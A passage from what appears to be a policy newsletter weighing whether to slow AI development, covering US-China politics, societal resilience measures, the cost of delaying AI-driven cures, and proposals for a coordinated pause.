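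Politics is a more immediate obstacle. Alberto reports that Trump rejected a slowdown in September, saying "whoever wins AI wins", and that the Chinese newspaper *Global Times* called Amodei's proposal an attempt to hold back China's AI. However, the White House took steps that month to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

### Resilience and the cost of waiting

Some researchers would put more effort into helping society withstand AI's effects than into slowing its development. Kapoor and colleagues, who expect the pace of AI's impact to depend on how quickly organisations change, call societal resilience the most neglected defence against its risks. Resilience means being able to absorb an attack or accident. A bank could require a person to approve any large payment by an AI agent, and a hospital could keep backups that no online system can reach. These measures would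 work against human criminals and against models from any company or country, including those that refused to slow down.

Chan and colleagues count similar measures as preparation. They suggest funding medical defences against biological attacks, writing emergency plans for mass unemployment or loss of control, and giving citizens' groups access to AI systems that could help them detect government abuses. But they point out that legal and physical safeguards can take years to build, which is also a reason to slow AI down. Resilience protects best against harms people already understand, and a superintelligence might find new ways to cause harm.

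In *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, Fist and Khan favour preparing for a slowdown but not starting one yet. They want the US government to choose policies that would do little harm if the risks turned out to be overblown. They argue that with the right preparation, society might be able to manage automated AI research while AI advances faster and spreads more widely than it does today.

They also warn that slowing AI could delay new cures and cheap robotic labour. Amodei, who wants to slow down, believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. His own father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. If a treatment would save a million lives a year, delaying it by a year would lead to a million more deaths. If the same delay cut the chance of human extinction by one percentage point, it would save about 80 million lives on average. The calculation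 depends almost entirely on whether the delay reduces that chance, which nobody can measure.

Semafor's *View* discusses the AI Futures Project's Plan A, under which the United States and China would pause frontier research together for a couple of years. It considers that level of cooperation unlikely, but argues that current capabilities could support years of innovation and economic growth even if frontier development stopped today.

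If its rivals don't slow down, a country can delay only until they catch up. Amodei estimates that US companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones, and he rejects a full pause partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. The longer waiting period, which Lifland estimates at three and a half to five months, would fit within that lead if Chinese developers didn't speed up. But Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international slowdown. If that failed, he would have the United States continue as slowly as it could without losing to China.
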